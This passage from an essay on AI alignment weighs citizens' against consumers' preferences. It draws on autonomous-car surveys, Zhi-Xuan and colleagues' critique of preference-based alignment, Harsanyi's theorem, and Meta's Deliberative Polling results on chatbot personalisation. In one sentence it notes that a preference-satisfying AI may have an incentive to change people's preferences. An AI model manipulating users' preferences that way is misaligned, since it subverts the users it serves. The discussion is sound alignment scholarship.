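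A regulator could therefore accept the citizens' moral judgment and still decide against a law, because buyers would defeat its purpose. The regulator would be planning around the buyers' answers without using them as a standard for how cars should behave.

The figures are tentative because the participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk in 2015, were imagining a product they couldn't buy. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the results reflect public feeling when the issue was very new, and *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) cautions against drawing early conclusions from such surveys. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) found that people generally spared the greater number in a virtual-driving experiment that included a self-sacrifice condition. That agrees with the citizens' answer,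 but the participants faced no real consequences if they crashed.

Medical chatbots can create the same split. A person might want chatbots to refuse other people's requests for unnecessary antibiotics but still want some for their own cold. Antibiotic resistance harms everyone, so what they want as a citizen should count for more. A citizen would have little reason to object to a request for a harmless but useless cough syrup, so the chatbot should say that the syrup doesn't work and let the user decide.

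### Are preferences the wrong target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that much of the search for the right kind of preference is misguided. They criticise what they call the preferentist approach to alignment, which assumes that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means satisfying preferences as far as possible, and that AI should therefore match people's preferences. In their view, people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are useful evidence about those things but shouldn't be what AI is aligned to.

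Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Adding up the answers might be a fair way to estimate users' enjoyment, but it leaves out what the same users think about writers' rights. The researchers suggest that copyright holders might have a veto here, however large the majority.

Preferences also change, and an AI that aims to satisfy them may have an incentive to change them. A common remedy is to aim for informed preferences, or what a person would want if they knew more or thought harder. This corrects for mistakes, but it doesn't help when people come to want something different without learning anything. Someone who adapts to an addictive app is no better informed than before, and neither is someone who drifts away from an old hobby. A developer needs some standard other than the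 person's preferences to decide which of these changes an assistant should accept.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI should follow standards suited to its role, which the people affected would negotiate. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. A general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, which doesn't presume to know what a user wants, leaves hard personal choices to the user, puts the user's values ahead of a passing request, and respects other people. On this view, an assistant should correct a patient's dangerous mistake even if the patient would rather it didn't, but the patient's preferences would still affect how it does so.

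They argue that much existing training already works this way, despite its name. Raters who judge whether a reply is harmless or truthful are applying a standard, not reporting what they would like for themselves.

Defenders of preferences can appeal to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that everyone's preferences, and the AI's, obey the axioms of expected utility theory, that everyone has the same beliefs, and that the AI prefers any option that everybody prefers. Then the AI's utility for an outcome x must be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

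U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem is a serious reason to add up preferences, but it doesn't determine the weights. In the earlier rash example, sixty people rated the reply that played down the mistake at 70 and the correction at 60, while forty rated them at 10 and 60. If the ratings measure utility, the correction wins with equal weights but loses if each of the forty counts for less than 0.3 of one of the sixty. Harsanyi defended equal weights separately, by asking what someone would choose if they were equally likely to turn out to be anyone. That is a moral argument about fairness, so even his version needs a standard that doesn't come from the preferences.

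It is also hard to compare how much different people want something. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* favours an approach that avoids such comparisons by keeping only the rankings that everyone shares. In the rash case, that would leave no ranking, because the sixty and the forty disagree.

A more practical objection to negotiated standards is that they only shift the disagreement to what the standards require. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on principles much more easily than on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences. But Nelson points out that everybody supports fairness in the abstract, while people disagree vehemently about what is fair in practice. People would probably disagree in the same way about what makes "a good assistant", just as PRISM participants asked for truthfulness but meant different things by it.

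Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that if people can't agree, an AI should follow norms they would hypothetically agree to. This is risky, because a company could claim an agreement that the public never made. They also suggest, more convincingly, that people can each have an assistant that follows their own goals where it has little effect on anyone else, and that they need shared standards only where one person's AI can harm another.

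Negotiation also takes time and organisation, which some groups have more of than others. Li warns that participatory methods burden communities with working out and communicating their values, so the results may depend on the institutions they have. A thumbs-up takes a second, and developers can collect it from people who would never attend a meeting. Developers should keep collecting such data, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right that it shouldn't be the target.

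### Asking people after they have talked

Deliberation is meant to produce more considered statements by giving people information and time to discuss it before they answer. Nelson recommends it because opinions about a new technology can change quickly as people learn more, while the values behind those opinions tend to be steadier.

The Meta experiment used a method called Deliberative Polling. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 1,545 of them spent a weekend discussing proposals for how chatbots should behave. They received arguments for and against each proposal, talked in small groups by video and asked experts questions. A control group of 1,108 people answered the same surveys without any discussion.

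The table gives the change in participants' average support on a scale from 0 to 10, minus the change in the control group. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Chatbots should use past conversations to improve the user's experience | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even if the user is not informed | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| If the user is informed | 0.05 | −0.39 | 0.90* | 0.00 |
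| If the user is informed and can delete the history | 0.57* | 0.33 | 0.99* | 0.51* |

Discussion made people more opposed to personalised chatbots that used their conversations secretly, and more supportive of ones that let them control that use. In the US, participants and the control group had almost the same average support for the secret version beforehand, so a difference in starting points can't explain the change.

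Most answers changed much less. Across 36 proposals in four countries, 30 of the 144 differences were statistically significant, compared with about 7 expected by chance. Average opinion on most proposals showed no clear change after a weekend of counterarguments, which is mildly reassuring about ordinary surveys. But averages can stay the same while individuals move in opposite directions, and the experiment could have missed small shifts.

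Some of the significant changes may also be artefacts. Only 39% of the people invited to the discussions took part, whereas 74% of the control group completed the second survey, so the two groups may have differed in motivation. In Germany they already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals. Support for relying mainly on national sources rose by 1.01, the largest German shift, but participants had started 0.70 below the control group. If part of that gap was due to chance, some of the rise would have happened without any discussion.

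Meta's involvement is a further concern. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries (in Spain, from 66% to 75%). An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials, and people may have become more positive because they learned something. But Meta has a chatbot to promote, so it has an interest in that result, and it would be better if organisations without such an interest ran these events.

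A deeper objection is that deliberation leaves participants no longer typical of the public they were supposed to represent. Hardly anyone who uses a chatbot has spent a weekend discussing it with experts, and a user who hasn't might reasonably ask why the participants' conclusions should bind anyone else.

Defenders can answer that the results show what the public would think under good conditions. That is valuable, but the agreement is again hypothetical, and it depends on what counts as good conditions. In the Meta experiment, just over half of the American participants still couldn't say what a hallucination was after the weekend. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes another response, in which media coverage brings in the people who were left out and advocates explain the participants' reasons to them.

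Developers could test this by showing the proposed rule and the participants' reasons to a new random sample of people who hadn't deliberated, and asking whether they would accept it. If most would, the rule has support from the actual public as well as from a hypothetical public that had deliberated. If most still reject it after reading the reasons, developers shouldn't claim that the public wants it, though they might have other grounds for adopting it, such as protecting a minority.

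A test like this would suit the results of a November 2025 forum, where 503 people in the US and India discussed AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants were wary of using agents for medical and financial tasks, but were open to it with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. People who weren't there could judge that condition in a few minutes.
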